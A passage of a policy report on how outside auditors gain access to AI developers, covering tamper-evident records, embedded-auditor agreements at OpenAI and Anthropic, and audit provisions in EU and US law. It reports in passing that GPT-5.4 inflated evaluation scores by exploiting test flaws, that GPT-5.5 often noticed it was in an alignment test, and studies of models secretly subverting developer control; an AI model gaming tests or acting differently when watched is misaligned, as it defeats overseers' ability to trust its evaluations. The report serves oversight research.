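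Using another company's model to read the records would help, though a developer may refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor. The auditor could instead run a freely downloadable model on the developer's premises. The auditor can test either model by planting known alterations in copies of the records and counting how many the model misses.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to see. But if the developer runs the summariser, the summary is only another statement by the developer. Attestation could eventually show which model wrote it, and lodged fingerprints could show which records the model read.

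### What still needs an observer

At the alert desk, protected records would expose some lapses with nobody watching, but not others.

| Lapse | Would protected records expose it? |
|---|---|
| A manager adds reading notes to old alerts or deletes the unread ones | Yes, if the company lodged a fingerprint before the change |
| Reviewers close 100 alerts without opening the transcripts | Yes, if the transcript server logs each opening |
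| An agent's action is missing from its transcript | Only with a second record that the agent's software doesn't write |
| A team trains a model on undeclared data | Often, if there is a lot of it and the auditor repeats an affected segment; not if it is a small addition |
| Reviewers agree among themselves to ignore one noisy tool | The quick closures would show, but not the reason |
| A reviewer opens a transcript and doesn't read it | Probably not |
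| A manager tells staff in person to clear the queue before a launch | No |

Protecting records from alteration may also change how people hide things. A manager who can't alter a log afterwards has to keep the event out of it, for example by running an agent on a machine without logging or giving an instruction over the phone. An auditor on site could therefore spend less time watching work that software already records, and more time finding out which machines have no logging, who can switch logging off, and which decisions staff make without writing them down.

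## On what terms have AI developers let auditors in?

An auditor has to enter the building, access the company's systems and question its staff to find out which machines have no logging. So far, AI developers have mostly allowed this voluntarily, through agreements they negotiate with each auditor. The terms of these agreements largely determine which lapses an audit can find and how much the public learns about them.

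Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host independent auditors with employee-level access, meaning the same access as the company's own risk-assessment or alignment staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised much the same for his company. Such employees can normally search the code, read colleagues' messages and ask anyone questions informally. In October, METR wrote that outsiders who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother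 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### What an agreement has to settle

Both sides have legitimate worries about almost every term.

| Term | What worries the developer | What worries the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | Code or training data could reveal methods to a competitor | The lapse may be in the part the developer leaves out |
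| Staff and messages | Chats contain personal and commercial matters, and a careless remark could end up in court | Approved staff may not know about a lapse, or may not dare to mention it |
| Devices and supervision | Copies of secret material could leave the building | Staff say less in front of a minder, and the company may see what the auditor searches for |
| Further requests | Open-ended demands take up engineers' time | The best leads often appear after the work has started |
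| Conflicts of interest | The auditor may work for a rival next | An auditor who hopes for more business may go easy on the company |
| Redaction and publication | A report could disclose secrets or describe the company unfairly | Readers may not see the evidence, or may not know that some is missing |
| Serious findings | Early publication could help an attacker | Managers may delay a repair or keep the finding to themselves |

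Some disputes are hard to avoid because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In the running example, an attacker who knew the rule for classifying alerts as serious would know how to avoid triggering a serious alert. But a reader who doesn't know the rule can't judge the significance of the claim that staff read every serious alert.

The legal worry is also real. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its main agreements with auditors. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state's lawyers could be interested in an auditor's notes about any of these incidents.

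In September, OpenAI published the principles it wants auditors to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include time to fix findings before publication. The delay is sensible for a security flaw in the monitoring software, which someone could exploit. It is harder to justify for the 100 unread alerts, because an attacker gains little from learning that staff didn't read them last quarter. An agreement could therefore allow a long delay for security flaws and a short one for all other findings.

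The practical terms can be strict. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring of internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops never left the premises.

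METR and Redwood found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose those redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. An agreement should therefore also say whether the auditor may return to test the repairs.

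### Anthropic and Accenture

Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded auditor. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says Faculty will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic also says that embedded auditors in general will have access comparable to an employee's, which lets them watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. With this access, they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

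This description comes closest to an audit of daily work like that of the alert desk, but it sets out intentions rather than settled terms. Anthropic said that many details were still being worked out and that no standards yet existed for what embedded auditors should see or how they should report. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic planned to add other auditors while Accenture planned to work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

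Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity in this area, while Accenture describes it more loosely as investment in AI safety. The sum is therefore a poor guide to how much auditing Faculty will do at Anthropic.

The choice was controversial because Accenture already had business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the independence of embedded auditors. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives its minimum conditions:

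- Leading AI companies should not own or govern the auditor.
- The auditor should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- No payment or other reward should depend on what the auditor finds.

On a plain reading, Accenture fails the second condition. The people who run the joint business group could lose a lot if Faculty published an embarrassing report, even though losing one client would not ruin Accenture, which had about $70 billion in revenue in its 2025 financial year. In its announcement, Accenture describes working "alongside" Anthropic's teams, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, describes "joining forces" with Anthropic. A financial auditor would probably avoid saying this about a client. Warner also told Reuters that auditors are only useful if people can trust what they report.

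Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. The Gujarat experiment combined pooled payment with random assignment of auditors. No AI developer has offered that combination. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their auditors, including those they don't pay.

Unpaid auditors can also have conflicts of interest. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. But friendships and shared views could also create conflicts, and these are harder to rule out than payment in a field with so few experts.

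### OpenAI's four auditors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for scope, a secure place to work on site, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

| Auditor | Time and people | What it examines | Main limits |
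|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No length given for the first assessment | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
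| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests and a handful of models; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | No length given | Training runs, through analysis of the models' internal computations | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI find faults in training and will publish some of what they learn. The newsletter thezvi compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but a company that OpenAI considered buying is still an odd choice of auditor.

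METR's terms give it more freedom, but within a narrow scope. It can set its own priorities, search the run's transcripts and monitoring records, and experiment on saved versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, see the model's reasoning and rewards from training runs, and be able to query intermediate versions. OpenAI may withhold information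 if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens its intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

That last rule would be hard for Apollo to enforce. If OpenAI withholds a file on security grounds, Apollo cannot check whether the file is also embarrassing. One remedy would be for OpenAI to list every file it withheld, with the reason and perhaps the date and length. A board member or a second auditor with higher clearance could then read a few of them, chosen at random.

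Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member, and they work on site with OpenAI's devices. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. Transluce can ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

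The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. The public will receive only findings about released models, although Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so readers most need to know about the models that the published report must leave out. However, Transluce may say if OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

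### Who may talk to the auditor

An embedded auditor can learn about unwritten rules from staff, but the November terms make this difficult. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), employees not on a list of approved contacts may approach Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, adds that none of the four auditors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

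OpenAI replies that auditors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Apollo can also suggest names. OpenAI adds that no standards for embedded audits exist yet, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

At the alert desk, the approved contact would probably be the manager or a senior engineer. Suppose a night-shift reviewer wants to tell the auditor that colleagues close alerts from one noisy tool without opening them. Under terms like Apollo's, the company would learn that the reviewer wanted to talk before the auditor heard the concern. Many reviewers would stay silent, and the auditor would not know they had withheld anything.

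Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Requiring a second source is fair because a single remark can be wrong, but that source may lie outside the agreed access. If the reviewer were right about the noisy tool and the auditor could not see the closing times, the auditor could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

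Reuters reports that developers were also discussing whether to have employees watch the embedded teams at work. This would make it easier to spot an auditor copying secrets, but it would also put a colleague or manager in the room whenever an employee talked to the auditor.

### Which methods do the terms allow?

The table applies the report's three methods to the terms that the companies and auditors have made public.

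| Agreement | Record review | Random inspection | Live observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Yes, of code and documents | No such right made public | Partly, on site with a companion |
| METR at OpenAI | Yes, for one training run | Possible within that run | Not part of the announced scope |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, within the agreed claims | Possible within what OpenAI supplies | Little, despite four months on site |
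| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, of selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Possible within the transcripts supplied | Little, despite six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Of training runs, but not of staff |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Yes, if the access matches the announcement | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

OpenAI's terms mainly allow record review and experiments on models. "On site" refers only to where the auditors sit and which laptops they use, and doesn't entitle them to sit beside a reviewer, attend a release meeting or turn up for a night shift. The newsletter thezvi considers it an embedded auditor's main job to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and objects that none of the four projects does this. The objection is mostly right, though Apollo will look at some of the company's monitoring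 and METR's second assessment might cover more.

Random inspection is possible only in a weak form, because Transluce will receive "a large number" of transcripts and can sample from those but not from the ones OpenAI keeps back. It would learn much more if it first received a list of all the transcripts, without their contents, and chose which ones to read. OpenAI could still refuse to hand over particular transcripts, but everyone could then count the refusals.

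A company can normally log what people do on laptops it manages, so the auditor should also assume managers may know which transcripts are in the sample as soon as it is drawn.

### Who has the last word on the report?

In October, before OpenAI announced its four agreements, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what auditors could publish, and that both still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. In September, Amodei had said that auditors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

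Both companies disputed the account, at least in part. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that auditors it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. But for new auditing firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides build a relationship. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information, and that auditors may disclose major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some auditors seemed to have progressed.

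The companies' replies matter more than the anonymous claims because they still leave a real restriction in place. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block its report. Anthropic's reason is understandable, since a new firm might not realise which technical details are secret, but a right to redact those details would address that. A right of approval also lets a company block a report that contains no secrets.

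Redaction requires someone to decide what is confidential. A contract seen by Reuters bars an auditor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the auditor learned on site, the auditor effectively needs the developer's approval to publish any findings from the visit. A narrower definition, with an outsider to settle disputes, would protect the same secrets and leave the developer less room to remove embarrassing facts.

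The terms have improved somewhat since the summer review, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. A redacted report is still incomplete, but readers are less likely to be misled if they know where the gaps are.

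Auditors may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that, in drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk that developers might stop inviting auditors after serious incidents. Bank supervisors in New York held back for a similar reason, although the banks could not have shut them out.

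Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary of a recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. It did the work under an unpaid agreement.

Developers also want to stop auditors from carrying secrets to competitors. One proposal would bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But there are few qualified auditors, and someone who has seen how two developers handle alerts is more likely to notice if one is unusually careless. Barring individuals would limit auditing less than barring whole organisations, because METR could still send different people to each company.

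### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI cast further doubt on its promise when it dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with that investigation and were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety.

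This second-hand account of the company's reason doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified. An employer can have good grounds to dismiss someone who discloses secrets, even to a well-meaning outsider, but the three might equally have shared something that a reasonable auditor needed. Anyone judging the dismissals would have to know what they shared, with whom and under what rules.

All three have since criticised the November agreements. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access rather than a specific job, and that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, given what Altman had already promised in public, and nobody had a good answer. Their dismissal may have made these former employees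 judge the company more harshly, but they had first-hand knowledge of its work with auditors.

Whatever the reason, other employees now have cause to be careful. Someone on the list of approved contacts may wonder whether answering an auditor's question fully could get them fired. The open letter asks for protection from retaliation. A developer could partly provide this by listing in writing the topics each approved employee may discuss, and by promising not to punish honest mistakes within those topics.

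### Does OpenAI's access meet the promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI calls the access "deep" and links the agreements to the voluntary White House accord that Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September. The accord requires independent assessment but does not specify how it should work, so these agreements may well satisfy it. They do not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access, because an employee would have Slack and could talk to colleagues without a list.

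Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would give OpenAI less say over what auditors examine. This criticism is fair, but it applies to nearly every voluntary audit. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Although thezvi also finds that the promise has not been kept, it describes the four auditors as good choices and welcomes the agreements as a first step.

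In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at the auditor Apollo, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving its auditors the access it had committed to. He said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that it was disappointing to see him try to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said that auditors had access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports both sides.

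The two accounts are compatible, because one run can be the largest OpenAI has ever done and still be a small part of what Apollo has to judge. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how firm the limit is.

The largest run is a sensible place to test Apollo's first claim, that training did not encourage subversion, because a problem there would make the claim false. But OpenAI did not pick the run at random, so a clean result would not carry over to other runs or stages of training. METR is also examining OpenAI's largest run, so the two auditors can check each other's work on it, but a second auditor does not help with the parts that neither can see.

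Checking the third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, requires records of that use, and training transcripts cannot replace them. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report being unable to reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) relays the same warning. Such a report would still be useful if it explained which records were missing. It would also show why the right to publish limitations matters, since the public might otherwise be reassured by Apollo's four months on site.

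### Access in grades

Employee-level access is the simplest demand, but auditors don't need it for every question. A developer could give access to its most sensitive material in stages, with tighter conditions at each stage, and many auditors would get much of what they want well before the last stage.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples of how much one additional step can reveal. In one, METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, GPT-5.4 could complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but people who reviewed the runs found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, so an auditor who saw only the scores would have accepted a figure about twice as high.

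In the second example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but it may have done so partly because it noticed the test. Apollo could read the model's written reasoning, and in 52 per cent of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. METR and Apollo have had access to such reasoning in OpenAI's tests since GPT-5, so this part of the November agreements is not new.

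A model might also recognise a test without writing this down. Auditors would then need access to its internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Developers guard these closely because the same access could help someone copy the model. The auditor could instead write an analysis program for the developer to run on its own computers, returning only the results. The auditor would need a way to check that the developer ran the right program on the right model, such as the hardware attestation that researchers are still developing.

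For the alert desk, the grades could look like this:

| Question | What the auditor needs | Conditions that limit leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody open every transcript within 24 hours? | Two lists of times, without any text | Remote access, or a program that the developer runs |
| Did reviewers judge the alerts correctly? | A few hundred transcripts | Reading on site, on the company's laptops |
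| Does the monitoring software catch a planted attack? | The running software | Testing on site with a companion |
| Why do reviewers close some alerts unopened? | Reviewers who speak freely, and their messages | A promise of confidentiality; technology helps little |

Graded access suits the first three questions, where the auditor knows in advance what to ask for, but not the fourth, because an unwritten rule tends to come up in a conversation about something else. Requiring auditors to justify every request therefore protects secrets well but is a poor way to find things they didn't know to ask about.

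### Auditors on the company's payroll

A developer could avoid many of these negotiations by employing auditors itself. Large companies commonly have an internal audit department, which checks other departments' work and reports to the board of directors instead of the managers it checks. Its members already have passes, laptops and a duty of confidentiality. They could read the alert desk's chat, draw a random sample every week and sit with the night shift without renegotiating a contract.

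Internal auditors are less independent than outside auditors because the company pays their salaries and they may hope for promotion into the departments they examine. The arrangement works better if the board, rather than the chief executive, appoints the head of internal audit, sets the budget and must approve that person's dismissal. Even then, the board may do nothing about a finding, and the public will not normally hear of it. Internal auditors are not auditors in this report's sense, so their work alone can't confirm a developer's public claims.

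Internal auditors could still make an outside audit much more effective. Suppose they have re-read 1,000 alerts during a quarter and passed them all. An outsider could repeat 60 of these reviews, chosen at random. If the internal team had wrongly passed 5 per cent of the alerts, the outsider would have about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one mistake. This would take little time on site, though the outsider would learn nothing about alerts that the internal team never received.

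At OpenAI, the board committee that will receive Transluce's full findings could also receive internal auditors' reports. Without those reports, a committee that meets occasionally and can't search logs itself would depend on managers to explain what an outside auditor had found and whether anyone had dealt with it. Internal auditors could also test the fixes after the outside auditors leave. METR and Redwood had not been able to do this when they published their summary in October.

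## What access does the law give auditors?

A developer that lets an auditor in voluntarily can refuse any request, and usually risks only criticism in the auditor's report. A law can make refusal punishable by a fine. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, and a federal bill was before the US Congress.

| Law | Who checks | What they may see | How often | What the public gets | If the developer refuses |
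|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 (in force) | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Documents and other information; the model itself | When the Commission asks | No report required | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No outside auditor required | – | – | The developer's own safety framework and reports | – |
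| Illinois' SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An auditor the developer hires | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Yearly | A summary and a redacted report | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | An auditor the developer hires | Materials, records, staff and systems | Yearly | A summary and a redacted report | A fine of up to $1 million a day |
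| FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors (bill) | A government-licensed organisation the developer hires | The same, unredacted and on request | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | A summary and a redacted report | A fine of up to $1 million a day |

None of these provisions mentions unannounced visits or gives an auditor an express right to watch staff at work.

### The European Union

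Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if that information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

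At the alert desk, the Commission could ask for the alert log and the transcript server's list of which transcripts were opened. By comparing them, it could find the 100 unread alerts, provided the company sent complete lists. Evaluating the model would reveal nothing about the reviewers. Neither article mentions interviewing staff or entering premises. The Commission gained its power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first information requests that month, so it has begun its supervision by requesting records by letter and reviewing them.

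EU lawmakers had already gone further for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can enter the premises of the largest platforms, examine their records and ask for explanations of their algorithms. These platforms must also hire auditors every year, give them access to data and premises, and answer their questions.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has a partial equivalent. If one company makes both a model and a product based on it, such as a chatbot, the Commission can use the EU's general product-safety powers on the product, which include unannounced inspections. But these powers are meant for products on the market, and it is doubtful whether they would cover how a company monitors agents it uses only internally.

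The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Charnock and colleagues note that its signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Code allows exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. These evaluations test the model, so they also would not show whether anyone reads the alerts.

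### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report certain incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

California's incident rule is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. Outsiders investigated the breach on terms OpenAI had agreed to, and SB 53 would not have given them access if OpenAI had refused. The state can also get evidence by suing, since a court can order a company to produce documents and make its staff testify, but that usually takes many months and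 starts after the harm.

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate auditors instead of developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as chapter 178 of the year's statutes. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk.

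SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and it gives the organisations no right of access. It may still create some demand for audits, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer might pay for an audit as legal protection, and would then have a reason to prefer an auditor who finds few problems, although the law bars fees that depend on the result.

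### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers. It applies to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

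The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act's main section, which requires the company to follow its published safety framework. If the company promised in its framework that a person would read every serious alert within 24 hours, the 100 unread alerts would be a deviation, and the auditor would have to describe it if it was material. The same section bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so the audit might also cover a promise on the company's blog, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

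In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The duty to assess internal controls in detail supports this reading. The access clause supports it less, because the clause covers "materials" and doesn't mention staff or systems. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, so the auditor may be on site only because the company wants to keep its papers there.

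An auditor could still argue for more access. The act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and financial auditors' standards treat observation and questions to staff as ordinary ways to test a control. They also let the auditor choose the sample, so an auditor who received only alerts that the developer had handled well could reasonably refuse to certify anything. How much access auditors gain this way will depend on the first auditors and perhaps on a court, since no audit has yet taken place.

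Staff who talk to the auditor may have little legal protection. The Illinois act bars developers from punishing safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, their superiors or certain colleagues. The auditor is not on that list. A night-shift reviewer who told the state attorney general about the unread alerts would be better protected than one who told the auditor, unless another law applied. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its contents with directors every quarter. An auditor could ask for those reports as necessary material and learn about a problem without exposing the reviewer.

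The company has 30 days to publish the auditor's report. It may make its own redactions, but it must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing the secrets they protect. State officials can ask for the report, but the company may make the same redactions in their copy. The act gives auditors no procedure for challenging a redaction they think goes too far.

Only the attorney general can sue for fines over a missing audit. The act does not make refusing auditors access a separate offence, so the state would probably have to argue that the company had failed to have the required audit performed. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state agency before they may operate in the state. After a hearing, the agency itself can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The filing requirement is somewhat like a licence, except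 that the act gives the state no power to withdraw it from a company that keeps auditors out.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would give auditors the widest access of any text here. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026 and that it went to two committees, with no further progress recorded by September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

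The bill would require two kinds of audit. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed auditor. That auditor would continuously assess whether the company's framework, monitoring and other precautions are adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

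Several rules would strengthen the licensed auditor's position compared with the private agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic:

- The auditor sends the report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first.
- The report must describe any material limit on access.
- Officials can see the unredacted report and rule on whether a redaction in the public version goes too far.
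- The government can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check repairs or after an incident.
- If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's use.

The developer would still choose the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before researchers changed the system there. The licence is meant to counteract this. The government could revoke it if models the auditor had passed proved inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives auditors a good reason to report weaknesses. But the bill would also make licensed auditors immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

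The bill does not provide for unannounced access. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says licensed auditors will have access "at any time", but the bill itself grants timely access "upon request", which gives managers some warning. An auditor with a permanent login to the transcript server could avoid giving that warning, but the bill leaves open whether the company must provide one.

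The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also says the bill would override state rules on audits and incident reports for these models, and is aimed in this respect at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If it passed before 2028, it could replace the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Developers might welcome a single national rule, but some in the industry resist the audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

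The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That risk may encourage companies to comply, but the accord gives their auditors no new legal rights.

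### What a refusal would cost

The maximum fines differ widely. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue refuses for 180 days to show its auditor the list of who opened which transcript. In Illinois, the fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million, and only if a court accepted that the refusal was a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine could reach $180 million. If the Commission had demanded the same list under the AI Act, it could fine the company up to $600 million.

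If handing over the list would lose the company a $10 million contract, paying the Illinois fine would be cheaper. Companies also care about their reputation and later fines, so few would decide on this comparison alone. But because the cap on the fine does not rise the longer a company refuses, the company has little reason to stop refusing.

### Inspectors who can walk in

Some older US laws give inspectors much stronger rights.

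| Where | What inspectors may do | What the power rests on | What a refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Keep an office on site and go wherever regular employees can | The operating licence | Fines, or suspension or loss of the licence |
| Meat plants | Examine animals at slaughter and enter every part of the plant by day or night | A ban on selling meat that has not passed inspection | The plant cannot sell its meat |
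| National banks | Examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | The bank's charter | Orders, fines and, in extreme cases, loss of the charter |
| Food and drug factories | Enter at reasonable times and inspect, without advance notice | A statutory right of entry | Prosecution; for drugs, the products also become illegal to sell |

Section 50.70 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations comes closest to what Amodei and Altman promised. A plant must give resident inspectors immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they identify themselves and meet the security and radiation rules. It must provide a rent-free office where nobody can see them or overhear their conversations. It must also ensure that employees do not announce an inspector's arrival to others on site unless the inspector asks them to. By contrast, OpenAI's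 auditors have no published right to a private conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list.

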